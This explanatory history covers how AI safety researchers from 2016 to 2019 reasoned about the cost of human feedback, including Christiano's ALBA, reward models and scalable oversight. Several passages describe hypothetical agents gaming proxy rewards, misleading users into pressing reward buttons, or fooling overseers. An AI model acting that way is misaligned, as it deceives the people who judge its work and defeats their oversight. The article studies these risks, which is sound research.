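# The assumption that human feedback would be scarce in AI safety writing, 2016–2019

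## How a reinforcement learner uses feedback, and why human judgements had to be counted

In machine learning, human feedback is a person's judgement of something an AI system did, which developers use to train the system. The judgement can be a score, a choice between two attempts, or a yes or no, and each one counts as a *label*. Between 2016 and 2019, a small group of researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, planned their work on the assumption that labels would be expensive and scarce. Paul Christiano, later a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, had been writing blog posts about the cost of feedback since 2015.

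The arithmetic of reinforcement learning helps explain why human feedback was expected to be scarce. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, a program infers a rule from examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs of animals labelled with their names. In unsupervised learning, it looks for patterns in data that has no such labels. In reinforcement learning, it takes a sequence of actions without being told the right ones, receives numbers for how things went, and learns to act in ways that increase their total.

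### An agent, a game and a score

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program, built at the AI laboratory DeepMind, that learned to play Space Invaders on the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The same design learned six other Atari games. The program is the *agent*. It repeatedly receives the picture on the screen and picks a joystick move. Its *policy* is the rule that determines which move it picks for a given picture. One game, from reset to game over, is an *episode*. After each move the agent receives a number, the *reward*, which in Space Invaders is the change in the score. The agent was not given the rules of the game or told which shapes were enemies.

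Reward often comes late. A shot takes time to land, and the move that made it possible may lie further back still; Mnih and colleagues point out that feedback on an action can arrive thousands of steps afterwards. Their method deals with this by training a neural network to estimate, for each situation *s* and move *a*, the total reward still to come, written Q(s, a). Distant rewards count for less, by a factor γ (a number below 1) for each step of delay. A perfect estimate would satisfy

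Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where r is the reward that follows the move, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the moves a′ available there, and E is the average over whatever may happen. During training the program compares its estimate for a move with r plus the discounted best estimate for the next situation, and adjusts the network to shrink the gap. The formula needs an r at every step. Most of the time r is zero, and the zeros matter as much as the points do.

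The program kept the last million frames in memory and reused them, so one reward could serve in many adjustments. But as the agent learns, its policy changes, and so do the situations it meets. Rewards from its earlier, weaker play give little information about the positions a better player reaches, so the agent keeps needing new rewards.

### What a person would cost in place of the score

Mnih and colleagues trained each agent on ten million frames that nobody watched. The rewards came from the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs Atari games on an ordinary computer. The program reads the score and, in most games, uses the change in score from one frame to the next as the reward (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012, *The Arcade Learning Environment*). It produces 60 frames a second in real time and up to 6,000 at full speed.

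A programmed reward does take a fixed amount of work to set up. According to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014), someone has to prepare each game separately by finding where the console's memory stores the score and which conditions end an episode. After that, subtracting the previous score from the current one takes almost no work, whether for the first frame or the hundred-millionth.

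A score can be a poor guide to good play. In a few games, including Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues got the best results from a policy that never really played and so never lost a point. Most tasks have no score at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. It isn't clear how anyone would write a reward for that as a function of the robot's sensors, but a person can look at the table and tell whether it is clean.

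So suppose a person replaces the score and rates every step. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, write the cost as a product:

human time = time per label × number of steps to label

If a person took one second to label each step, labelling 100 million steps would take about 27,800 hours, or some 14 working years of 2,000 hours. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that would cost roughly $200,000 for one agent learning one game. The emulator alone, at full speed, can run 100 million frames in under five hours.

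One second is a reasonable guess, since Saunders and colleagues measured an average of 0.8 seconds per observation when a person watched an agent play Pong and blocked certain moves. They treat 0.1 seconds as the shortest time a person could take. At that speed the total is still 2,800 hours. They estimated that watching 100 million frames, which they thought an agent might need to explore one of the harder Atari games, would take at least a year.

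The figure of 100 million frames is debatable. Ten million would reduce the 14 years to 1.4, and the time would fall further because agents usually choose a move only every few frames. But people would have to repeat the judging for each new game and each failed attempt. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for one Atari game could not play another well, and researchers seldom get a method right on the first run. Christiano and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" and thought that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

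### TAMER, or teaching by keypress

People had already taught agents by hand. Knox and Stone introduced a method that later writers kept returning to in *TAMER* (2008), and tested it more fully in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. The agent never sees the game's score. It keeps a model of how strongly the trainer would approve of each move in each situation, and plays the move with the highest predicted approval. When the trainer presses a key, the program adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its prediction and the press. When the trainer presses nothing, the program leaves the model unchanged, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or quit.

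Knox and Stone had a good argument for why learning from human feedback should be quick. A learner that sees only a game score has to work out which of many past moves earned the points. A person watching Tetris already knows that a badly placed piece will cause trouble ten pieces later, and can disapprove at once. The feedback therefore applies to the last moment or two of play, so the agent doesn't need to add up future reward and the problem becomes supervised learning.

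Human feedback helped Tetris agents learn quickly, but only up to a low level of play. Nine people trained the agents, which cleared about 66 lines on average by the third game. A rival method that also learned during play cleared 5 lines at that point and needed some 120 games to reach 50. The instructions that Knox and Stone read to trainers mention only about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes for the real session. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could get the agent to play any better. By contrast, programs that searched for policies on their own eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, after thousands of games.

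A person with a keyboard can judge single moves in Tetris because the agent acts less than once a second. In the other test, Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label single actions. Knox and Stone spread the credit for each press over the car's actions between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. That window held about three actions, and there was no way to tell which of them the trainer meant. Nineteen people trained these agents. On average, the agents beat a well-tuned standard learner for the first five episodes and were about level with it after that. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better.

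Other researchers read the keypress differently. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, survey the alternatives, among them a 2013 method named Advise, which takes each press as a vote on whether a move was right. If the trainer is correct with probability C, and a move has Δ more "right" votes than "wrong" ones, the agent's confidence in the move is

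C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

A lead of two votes gives 94% confidence when the trainer is right 80% of the time, but reaching the same confidence takes a lead of seven when the trainer is right 60% of the time. The number of labels needed therefore rises steeply as their quality falls.

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks on raw input such as pixels, made this way of working impractical. In some of the earlier methods, as Christiano and colleagues observe, the agent learned only during episodes in which the trainer gave feedback. That works for a fifteen-minute session but not for Atari games, where a good policy takes thousands of hours of experience. TAMER avoids this problem in principle, because the agent can keep using its model of the trainer after the trainer leaves. Christiano and colleagues object that Knox and Stone tried TAMER only in much simpler settings,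 where an agent can learn the desired policy fairly quickly. Learning was probably quick partly because Knox and Stone used a linear model over hand-designed features, which leaves little to learn, whereas a network that starts from pixels must first learn to recognise objects such as a paddle.

Speed was another obstacle. Bellemare and colleagues had their Atari agents act 12 times per second of play, much faster than Knox and Stone thought a person could label individual steps.

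### Ways to get by with fewer labels

Total labelling time is the time per label times the number of labels. The number of labels is easier to reduce, and researchers of the period tried to reduce it in three ways.

One way to reduce the human time needed is to train a network, called a *reward model*, to predict a person's judgements. The person labels some of the agent's behaviour, developers train the network on those labels, and the network then supplies the reward at every step. If the person labels one step in a thousand, the 27,800 hours become 28. Knox and Stone had already done this on a small scale before Christiano and colleagues did it for Atari games in 2017. The drawback is that the agent now trains against a *proxy*, a signal that takes little human time to produce and usually, but not always, matches the person's judgement. Training therefore pushes the agent towards whatever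 the model overrates.

Another method is to choose which cases to ask about, which machine-learning researchers call active learning. Most frames of a game look like thousands of others, so labelling one of them adds almost no information. Saunders and colleagues imagine an overseer who takes a break while the agent moves through rooms it has already visited and returns when the agent is about to enter a new one. The program then needs a measure of its uncertainty. Developers can get a rough measure by training several reward models on the same labels and asking the person about the cases where the models' predictions differ. This is risky for rare disasters, because the program must always call the person when a new kind of disaster is near.

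The remaining approach is to learn from unlabelled experience. Suppose the agent plays a thousand games of Space Invaders and a person scores ten. The agent can still use the other 990 to learn, without a person's judgement, how the invaders move, how long a shot takes to land and what usually happens before a game ends. In 2016 this became a research problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

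These methods can be combined, and they all reduce the number of labels needed, but not the time each label takes. That time grows with the difficulty of the task, from a second to judge a frame of Pong to perhaps an afternoon to judge a long contract.

### What "scarce" can mean

How much such savings help depends on why labels are scarce, and the word covers three situations that are easy to run together.

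Each label may be expensive, but a large enough budget solves that problem. A thousand people could split the 100 million Atari steps between them and finish in about 28 hours each, for the same $200,000. Whether that is too much depends on what the trained system is worth, so an argument based on price can stop holding when developers get richer, even if the technology hasn't changed.

Labels may be scarce even when there is plenty of money to pay for them. If an agent manages a factory and each attempt takes a month, there are only twelve outcomes a year to judge, however many judges are available. Every learner whose behaviour keeps changing has a milder version of this problem, because nobody can label a good agent's play until training has produced one. Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that people also raise their standards as the agent improves, which would make old labels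 out of date even for moves the agent still makes. The remedies are to run many copies of the agent at once or to learn more from each label.

Feedback may also be scarce because few people can give a correct label. This difficulty doesn't arise in Atari games, since nearly anyone can see whether a ship blew up. Zhang and colleagues stress that a trainer needs only to judge the task, not to perform it well, and they report an experiment in which an agent came to play better than its trainers. Judging a video game is much easier than playing it well, but the difference may be much smaller for a mathematical proof or a piece of security software. Few people can judge those competently, so a thousand hired raters would add labels without adding many correct ones. The limiting case is a trainer who is right only half the time. In the Advise formula, C is then one half, and the agent's confidence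 stays at 50% for every value of Δ.

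## 2015 and early 2016: Paul Christiano's posts on the cost of feedback, and the ALBA proposal

Christiano worked out his ideas about feedback on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which he described as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, supported the blog with a grant. Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, carried copies of many of the posts. *Scalable AI control*, on Arbital, contains his definition of "AI control", his term at the time for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want to the best of the systems' abilities. He wanted to shrink the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue anything else.

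The cost of feedback can create such a gap. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a sales assistant on the revenue it brings in, which a program can count almost for free. A more scrupulous competitor trains its assistant on whether customers bought something they needed, which a person has to judge by reading each conversation. If the competitor can't pay for enough reading, its assistant will be worse or more expensive, and may never reach customers. So Christiano looked for methods that relied on human judgement but cost about as much as methods that didn't.

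### A score that fits only one answer

Christiano set out the difficulty in a post called *Efficient feedback*, probably in 2015. The Arbital version has no date, but the blog's list of posts includes it and omits the two proposals he published in February 2016.

His example is a system that answers questions in ordinary language. Developers usually train one by collecting questions, having people write answers, and training the system to reproduce those answers. Christiano disliked that this treats every answer unlike the human one as worthless. Developers can give partial credit for similar answers, or collect several good answers to each question, but they then have to tune the scheme for each subject. Imitation also ties the system to human habits. It won't learn to use formulaic language where that is the clearest it can manage, or to admit ignorance of a common-sense fact that every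 human writer knows. Nor will it learn to do better than the human writers on questions it finds easy.

Another problem arises in conversation, where users may explain the system's mistakes to it in great detail. People seldom do that with each other, so a database of human questions and answers would then contain almost nothing like the messages the system receives.

Scoring avoids these problems. Developers ask the system a question, and a person rates its answer. The system can answer in its own words, and developers can draw the questions from its real conversations. But the ratings don't stay useful the way labelled photographs do.

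Once a person has labeled a photograph "dog", that label can be used to score any program's guess, because every other category is wrong. A rating of a written answer applies only to that answer. Twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand can make 10⁸⁰ sequences, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, a new system will rarely produce an answer that someone has already rated. Developers therefore can't build one big database of ratings and train every later system on it. Ratings also become outdated within a single training run, because the system's answers change as it learns. If developers need 10,000 fresh ratings at each of fifty stages (again, invented figures), they need half a million, and they must collect a new set for the next system.

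Systems that act in a complex environment have the same trouble for another reason: different programs get into different situations. Christiano cited Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work on imitation, where a learner may need a person's guidance on the situations it reaches itself. A program that learns to steer by copying a good driver will drift a little, and the driver's record doesn't show how to recover from a drift the driver never made.

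The argument is a bit weaker in practice than in theory. Old ratings of other systems' answers don't fit a new answer exactly, but a network that has learned from them what people like may still rate it fairly well. One would have to measure how quickly the old ratings become less useful as systems change, and Christiano had no such measurements.

### Remedies, and a choice between scores and comparisons

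As his main remedy, Christiano proposed training an evaluator (a reward model) alongside the question-answering system, so that the evaluator kept learning from ratings of the system's latest answers. He thought the idea was straightforward but suspected that it would be hard to get working well.

Christiano wasn't sure whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare several proposed answers, but he saw an advantage in comparisons. A coherent sentence might deserve nine out of ten early in training, when most answers are nonsense, but only two later on. An evaluator that gives scores therefore needs constant readjustment as standards rise, whereas a judgement that one answer is better than another stays true. Knox and Stone had suspected that their trainers' standards drifted in the same way.

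His other two remedies, active learning and semi-supervised learning (from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones), were already standard topics in machine learning. Christiano argued that alignment would need its own version of this research. The usual research problem assumes that labelled data of any kind is hard to get, but an alignment developer might have plenty of ordinary labelled data, such as human answers to human questions, and very few judgements of what the current system does. He also thought researchers should feel free to change the question they put to people. They could then ask for a comparison, a correction or a reason, whichever gives the most information per minute.

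### Why he thought the cost mattered

Christiano argued in *Efficient feedback* that some alignment approaches he expected to keep working as systems became more capable needed so much interaction with people that the cost could prevent anyone from using them. He believed that more interaction generally makes a system easier to align, so cheaper feedback would make the safer methods more competitive.

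Christiano also wrote that the expense of human feedback was already a serious obstacle to experiments in 2015. His example was research on training systems to explain their own behaviour. Many researchers wanted to extract understandable decisions from trained models, but he knew of nobody who trained models on labelled explanations to get them. People would have to judge the explanations the system itself produced, because the number of possible explanations is enormous, the right kind may depend on the system, and a machine's explanations may look nothing like a person's. He thought that without money to pay for these judgements, researchers could hardly begin except on toy problems.

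Christiano treated the present difficulty as evidence for the future one, but this inference is weak. An individual with a research grant runs out of money for raters long before a company with a product to sell does. The grant-holder's limit shows that labels cost money, but not that the cost will stop a developer for whom a good system is worth millions. The post gives no figures for the price of a rating or the number of ratings a system would need. The claim about experiments doesn't depend on those figures, because anyone who wants to try a method now has to pay for the labels now.

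### Cheap labels that predict dear ones

In *Semi-supervised learning from side information*, published on 5 February 2016, Christiano turned to labels that differ in quality as well as price. Suppose developers want to know what a person would conclude after thinking about a question for two days, but can't pay for that much thought on every question. The same person's answer after a minute is cheap and probably related to their answer after ten minutes, which is more closely related to their answer after an hour or two, and so on up to the two-day answer, which counts as ground truth.

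Developers collect many of the quick answers and fewer of each slower kind, then train a predictor for each step from one answer time to the next. One learns to guess the ten-minute answer from the question and the one-minute answer, another learns to guess the hundred-minute answer from the ten-minute one, and so on. Each predictor has to learn only how somewhat more reflection tends to change a person's mind. Developers use the few two-day answers to correct the predictors' errors.

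An invented example shows how much time this can save. Suppose people spend one minute on each of 10,000 questions, ten minutes on each of 1,000, a hundred minutes on each of 100, and a thousand minutes, or about two working days, on each of 10. Each group takes 10,000 minutes, so all four take about 670 hours, or four months of one person's work. Spending two days on each of the 10,000 questions would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years.

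The saving depends on the slow answers differing from the quick ones in regular ways that can be learned from few examples. If long reflection usually refines a first impression, ten examples may teach the predictors a lot. If it instead overturns the first impression, but only on one question in a hundred, the ten questions at the top have about a 10% chance of including such a case. Without one, the predictors would pass the first impression up the ladder, and nobody would notice. This is tolerable in most applications, but more worrying if the questions on which people change their minds only after long reflection are also the ones with the highest stakes.

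### The claim that alignment could cost almost nothing extra

Christiano was more optimistic about the total cost in *AI control on the cheap*, another undated post that Arbital reproduced. He thought an aligned system could need only "modest additive overhead", a fixed extra cost that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem or the ability of the system. If the extra labels cost $1 million, they would add 10% to the cost of a $10 million training run and 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion one.

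Christiano argued this for a design he called counterfactual oversight. The system learns to choose actions that a careful overseer would rate highly and acts on its own, while the overseer examines only a small sample of the actions to provide training data. The overseer can take a long time to judge an action because the system takes most actions without waiting for a judgment. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano wrote that even an entire democracy could serve as the overseer, though he acknowledged that there would be practical issues. He argued that oversight adds no overhead once the system is in use, because the system acts immediately on what it has learned.

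That leaves the training. Christiano first asked when the overseer's score is good enough. Write A(a) for the score that the overseer would give an action a, and V(a) for how good the action really is by human values. The system can't do any harm by maximising A instead of V if, for every action and any evidence e that the system might have,

E[ A(a) | e ] = E[ V(a) | e ]

where E[ … | e ] is the average that the system would expect given the evidence. The overseer doesn't have to be right about everything, only to take account of whatever the system could work out about V. Christiano thought this realistic because the overseer can put in much more effort than the system did. He imagined spending several hours on a decision that the system made in a minute, with hundreds of queries to AI assistants as capable as the system under review.

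He also had an answer for how to afford such expensive scores. Suppose a cheap reward R exists, such as the money the agent earned. Developers give the agent R in every trial. In a small fraction ε of trials they also ask the overseer for A, and add a correction to the reward of

(A − R) / ε

Suppose the agent makes a sale and earns R = 0.8, but the overseer finds that it misled the customer and scores the sale A = 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the correction is −0.5 divided by 0.1, or −5. The agent earns 0.8 on nine out of ten such sales and 0.8 − 5 = −4.2 on the tenth. The average is 0.3, the same as the overseer's score, though the overseer checks only a tenth of the sales.

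Less frequent feedback makes the reward noisier. With ε = 0.01 the average is still 0.3, but the correction is now −50 and arrives once in a hundred sales. The typical swing in the reward grows from 1.5 to about 5, so the agent needs more trials to average it out. The method saves overseer time by using more trials, which is worthwhile as long as trials are easy to run.

Better predictions of the overseer's score reduce the noise. Christiano suggested training a model A′ to predict that score from everything available, including R, and using A′ as the usual reward, with corrections of (A − A′)/ε. He thought ε could then be about as small as the model's typical error. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the model is usually off by 0.05, the overseer would be needed in one trial out of twenty, and a typical correction would be about 1, no larger than the range of scores.

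This works well when the errors are small and spread evenly. Suppose instead that A′ errs on only one kind of trial, which comes up once in ten thousand trials and which it rates 1 when the overseer would rate it 0. Its typical error (root mean square) is 0.01, so by the rule the overseer checks one trial in a hundred. The overseer then catches the bad kind once in a million trials, and the agent receives a correction of −100 each time. The corrections are right on average, but over a few hundred thousand trials the agent would probably never receive one. Christiano knew of a limit of this sort. He wrote that the wish to handle adversarial errors, rather than the amount of information the agent needs, sets the minimum rate of checking.

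Christiano's deeper reason for optimism was that an agent mostly has to learn how the world works, which it can do from unlabelled experience. People need to teach it only the difference between doing the task and doing it in a way they approve of. If that difference stays the same size as agents improve, human feedback adds only a fixed amount of work. But a stronger agent can find ways of earning R that nobody had thought of. Someone would have to notice and disapprove of each one, so the number of labels would grow with the agent's ability. Christiano's best guess was that the extra burden would be minimal, but he admitted that he had no idea how to make part of the argument rigorous.

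Christiano wrote that society could probably cope if aligned AI were 10% more expensive, or even twice as expensive. He aimed for zero extra cost anyway, because he suspected that many designs with a seemingly minor inefficiency would turn out to be completely impractical.

### ALBA, or how a judge gets stronger

All of these schemes eventually need somebody to give the right answer, and even a careful person may not know it. A Future of Life Institute article about Christiano's work illustrates this with two examples. An evaluator can decide whether a phone should have pinged during a call by studying the transcript and asking the phone's owner. But someone who hasn't mastered chess may criticise a computer's move and later realise it was correct.

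Christiano published his proposal for this case, *ALBA*, on 23 February 2016. It builds a series of agents, each of which, with help, judges the next.

The process starts with a person, who trains a weak agent by scoring what it does. The agent is weak enough that the person can judge its work reliably. In an invented example, an agent summarises single clauses of a contract, and a lawyer scores each summary against its clause. After many scores the agent, A₁, writes summaries that the lawyer would approve of. The lawyer does all the labelling at this level.

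Next, developers make A₁ slower but stronger by giving it more time, tools and copies of itself. Fifty copies might each summarize a clause, while another compares the summaries to look for contradictions. Together they form a judge, B₁, that can assess a whole contract, which A₁ can't do in a single attempt. A person may also take part by handing out the questions and combining the answers. Christiano called this step capability amplification.

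B₁ then replaces the lawyer and scores the work of a new agent, A₂, which learns to review a whole contract in one attempt. This step was later called distillation, because a single fast agent learns to do what a slow group of agents can do. Developers amplify A₂ into B₂, which might compare fifty contracts and find where a company has promised the same thing twice. B₂ then trains A₃. The loop continues as long as each judge is more capable than the agent it scores. By 2018 the approach was called iterated distillation and amplification.

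Human labels go into the bottom level, and from A₂ upwards most or all of the scores come from models. The agents at each level learn to choose the next action that will score best, without adding up scores far into the future. The judge therefore has to plan ahead, rating each action by where it is likely to lead, as Knox and Stone's trainers did in Tetris. A judge that thinks further ahead takes longer over each label.

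### What each level can afford

Supervision still costs money when models replace people, since a judge made of fifty agents costs at least fifty times as much to run as a single agent. To keep supervision affordable, Christiano proposed that the judge score only a fraction of training rounds, roughly equal to the cost of running the learner divided by the cost of the supervision.

If a training round costs c to run, a label costs J, and the judge scores a share s of the rounds, each round costs c + sJ on average. When s = c/J, judging costs as much as running the rounds, so supervision doubles the cost of training. Above that share, most of the money goes to judging.

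The table uses invented prices for a million episodes. Running the learner costs $0.001 an episode, or $1,000 in total. A person's label costs $1, and a model judge's costs $0.05, the price of fifty agent runs at $0.001 each.

| Judge | Price of a label | Share it can score | Labels in a million episodes | Cost of labelling them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $1.00 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |
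| Model | $0.05 | 2% (1 in 50) | 20,000 | $50,000 |

In both rows, labeling that share of episodes costs $1,000 and brings the total to $2,000, the doubling that Christiano thought society might tolerate. If developers accept only a 10% increase in cost, a person can score one episode in 10,000 and the model one in 500.

Under this rule, the share of episodes that a person scores does not depend on the developer's budget. A developer with ten times the money can run ten times as many episodes and buy ten times as many labels, but the person still scores one episode in a thousand. By this measure, labels stay scarce for as long as running the learner is much cheaper than judging it. The number of labels does grow, though, from 1,000 to 10,000. If an agent needs a fixed number of labels to learn what people want, as Christiano hoped in *AI control on the cheap*, then a larger budget solves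 the problem. Whether the share or the number matters more depends on how much a learner can get from the episodes that nobody scores.

The share also depends heavily on how much the learner costs to run. If an episode cost $1 instead of a tenth of a cent, because the agent worked on a long task with a large network, having a person score every episode would cost the same as running them. This assumes a label still costs $1, but it would cost more if the person had to check an hour's work.

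Moving from human to model judges helps less than the table suggests, because $0.05 is low for the kind of judge Christiano had in mind. With 300 queries to agents at $0.001 each, a label would cost $0.30, and the judge could score one episode in 300. If each verdict also takes three hours from a person paid $20 an hour, the label costs more than $60, and the affordable share falls to about one in 60,000. That share stays the same at every level as long as each amplified judge uses the same number of copies and each new agent costs about as much as the last. Judging gets cheaper as agents improve only if they need less help to judge well.

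Whatever feedback costs, nearly all episodes in ALBA go unscored. The agent has to learn from 49 unscored attempts out of 50, or 999 out of 1,000, and developers still want it to do well on all of them. Christiano wrote in the proposal that without efficient learning from unlabelled data, "the cost of oversight will be prohibitive". ALBA therefore depended on a technique that researchers hadn't yet shown to work for agents. Three months later, he presented that technique as a separate research problem, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

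### The critics

The fullest criticism came from Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the theory of safe AI. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Taylor (2017) objected that ALBA could align only systems that get their abilities from learning. She wrote that the approach works for object recognition, because people can give feedback on it, but not for philosophy, because there is no comparable feedback. Although people can rate philosophical arguments, their own philosophical ability doesn't come just from being rated, and the rater needs some way of reasoning that the ratings don't explain.

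She doubted that, for some kinds of thinking, any score exists from which a system could learn what matters. If none exists, paying for more scores wouldn't help. Christiano agreed that AI has drivers other than learning, but replied that learning was currently the dominant part of powerful AI and posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques, so it was the right part to work on.

Taylor also found the proposal hard to analyse. Besides capability amplification, ALBA relied on informed oversight and red teaming. In informed oversight, the judge must understand enough about how an agent chose its action to score it properly. In red teaming, an adversary searches for situations in which the agent would behave badly, so that developers can train on them. Taylor thought each of these plausible, but she didn't see how to prove anything about them, because a proof would need a mathematical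 model of how people with limited time reason, and no suitable model existed. She argued that being told something is plausible doesn't give a researcher much to act on. Christiano expected to make progress without a formal theory of human reasoning, by using plausible empirical assumptions with good evidence behind them.

In the discussion under her post, one commenter argued that before trusting an amplified judge, developers would want to compare its verdicts with what a group of people would conclude after long deliberation in good conditions. For some questions, including philosophical ones, nobody can collect those conclusions, and even where people can, the comparison might miss unusual cases in which the judge and the group would disagree. Christiano answered that an aligned system needn't share the conclusions people would reach on reflection, but it needs to be competent and to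 help them stay in control while they reflect. He compared the judge to a toaster made by an engineer less capable than its owner. The owner watched it being built, saw it make toast, and uses it without a theory of how engineers think. The commenter replied that people have long experience with toasters and that no clever adversary is waiting to exploit a toaster's flaws. That reply seems right as far as it goes. An error in a judge matters more than an error in an appliance because developers train the next agent to score as highly as possible by that judge.

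Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thought ALBA was good in practice but flawed in principle. He objected to the idea that an agent can stay aligned while it becomes more capable. In his example, the person who trains the first agent gives scores that match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few odd ones that the person thought to test. In the best case, every later agent inherits the same standard. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to push the world far outside the circumstances in which the standard was tested, and it keeps maximising the same score with disastrous results. Armstrong said that alignment failed in one sense at that last agent, and in other senses at the first agent or even at the person. The goal itself had not changed, so the cause was the growth in capability.

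Christiano replied that by an aligned agent he meant one that is trying its best to do what people want, so an agent that acted clearly against human interests would fail that definition even if it followed its score closely. He saw getting a trained system to behave well in unfamiliar situations as a general problem of reliable machine learning, which he could treat separately from choosing rewards. Another participant pointed out that amplified judges are supposed to give better feedback than the person the amplification starts from, so the standard shouldn't stay fixed at what one person first imagined. Armstrong's case does show that it matters which situations the early labels cover, since a few dozen scores of the right unusual situations might have prevented the disaster, while a thousand more scores of ordinary behaviour wouldn't have.

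Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote a longer critique that MIRI (2018) posted on its blog that May. He complained that he couldn't see any concrete setup, with all its details fixed at once, in which the whole scheme worked. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano would answer it locally in a way that, in Yudkowsky's opinion, made some other difficulty worse.

Taylor and Armstrong both assumed that developers could pay for ALBA's labels, and asked whether the result would be safe or could be analysed. The scepticism about cost came from readers of Christiano's blog. He reported that several commenters doubted his methods could get anywhere near zero overhead, and worried that oversight would be more expensive than he thought. He wrote *AI control on the cheap* partly to answer them.

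Taylor described why the cost mattered so much to Christiano, in what she called a caricature of his strategy. In this picture, well-meaning actors can't rely on stopping reckless ones, so they must build systems as powerful as the reckless ones build and make them do good things. An aligned system that costs five times as much can't compete. Taylor thought powerful actors could coordinate better than this picture allows. Christiano said he didn't assume they couldn't, and that he saw alignment as a first line of defence alongside things like regulation. He agreed that good coordination could make up for technical weakness, which implies that the tolerable cost of labels depends partly on politics.

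## May to December 2016: semi-supervised reinforcement learning and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

ALBA left almost every episode unscored, so Christiano needed agents that could also learn from unscored episodes. His post *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, dated 6 May 2016, presented this as a research problem in its own right. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, but it sees its reward in only some of the episodes. Its performance is still the reward it earns across all episodes, including those whose reward it never sees.

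The problem has two forms. In one, the agent receives rewards for a random subset of episodes, perhaps one in a hundred. In the other, it uses active learning to choose which episodes to have labeled.

An ordinary algorithm can handle either form by ignoring unlabelled episodes, but it then learns very slowly. If it needs 10,000 scored games and one game in a hundred is scored, the agent has to play a million games.

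### What a label is worth in episodes

A method that uses fewer labels may need more episodes, so comparing methods requires a rate of exchange between the two. Christiano proposed the yardstick

N + 1000F

where N is the number of episodes and F is the number of episodes with feedback. A lower total is better. One label costs as much as a thousand episodes, the same ratio as in the invented prices for ALBA's human judge.

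Suppose an ordinary learner plays well after 10,000 episodes, all of them labelled. Its total is 10,000 for the episodes plus 10,000,000 for the labels, or 10.01 million. Another method takes 20,000 episodes but uses feedback on only 200. Its total is 20,000 + 200,000 = 220,000, about 45 times lower, even though the agent played twice as long. With the same 1% of episodes labelled, the learner that discards unlabelled episodes has to play a million to collect its 10,000 labels. Its total is 11 million, which is worse than labelling everything.

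The formula also limits how many extra episodes a method can justify using to save labels. Eliminating 100 of those 200 labels is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than 100,000 extra episodes. But the figure of 1,000 episodes per label is a guess, and it would be far too high for an agent whose episodes are slow or expensive to run. The formula also leaves out the agent's final performance, so it can only compare methods that reach the same standard.

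### Button presses as evidence

Christiano thought that rare rewards could make an agent safer as well as cheaper to train. Suppose a user presses a button whenever an assistant does well, and developers train the assistant to get as many presses as possible. Misleading the user into pressing the button earns as much reward as doing the work. Suppose instead that presses don't count as reward, but once in a thousand tasks someone spends a day finding out what the assistant really did, and their judgment defines success. The presses are then evidence about how the other 999 tasks went.

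Suppose that half the assistant's jobs are good, and that the user presses the button after 90% of the good jobs and 10% of the bad ones. A press then means a 90% chance that the job was good. If the assistant tricks the user into pressing after 90% of the bad jobs as well, it earns no reward for the deception, a press leaves the chance at 50%, and the assistant learns nothing until the next thorough check.

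It follows fairly directly that deception no longer benefits the agent, provided the thorough check catches it. It is less clear that the agent would make an effort to keep the user well informed. It would do so only if the training method gives weight to what the agent can learn for later tasks. A method that only raises the reward of each episode separately gives the agent no reason to preserve evidence for the next one.

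The argument also assumes that a reliable evaluation exists but is too expensive to use often. If the assistant can fool the investigator too, training rewards it for doing so. Some people could spend a month checking a chess move or a company's accounts and still approve bad work. Christiano meant ALBA's amplified judges to provide reliable evaluations in these cases, but nobody had yet built such a judge.

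### The office-cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) took up the idea six weeks later. The paper came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Christiano. It sets out five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. One of them, which the paper calls scalable oversight, arises when the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but can't evaluate it often. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), an announcement by Christiano and Greg Brockman, explains scalable oversight as pursuing goals "for which feedback is very expensive". The phrase later came to refer mostly to supervising systems whose work people cannot judge unaided.

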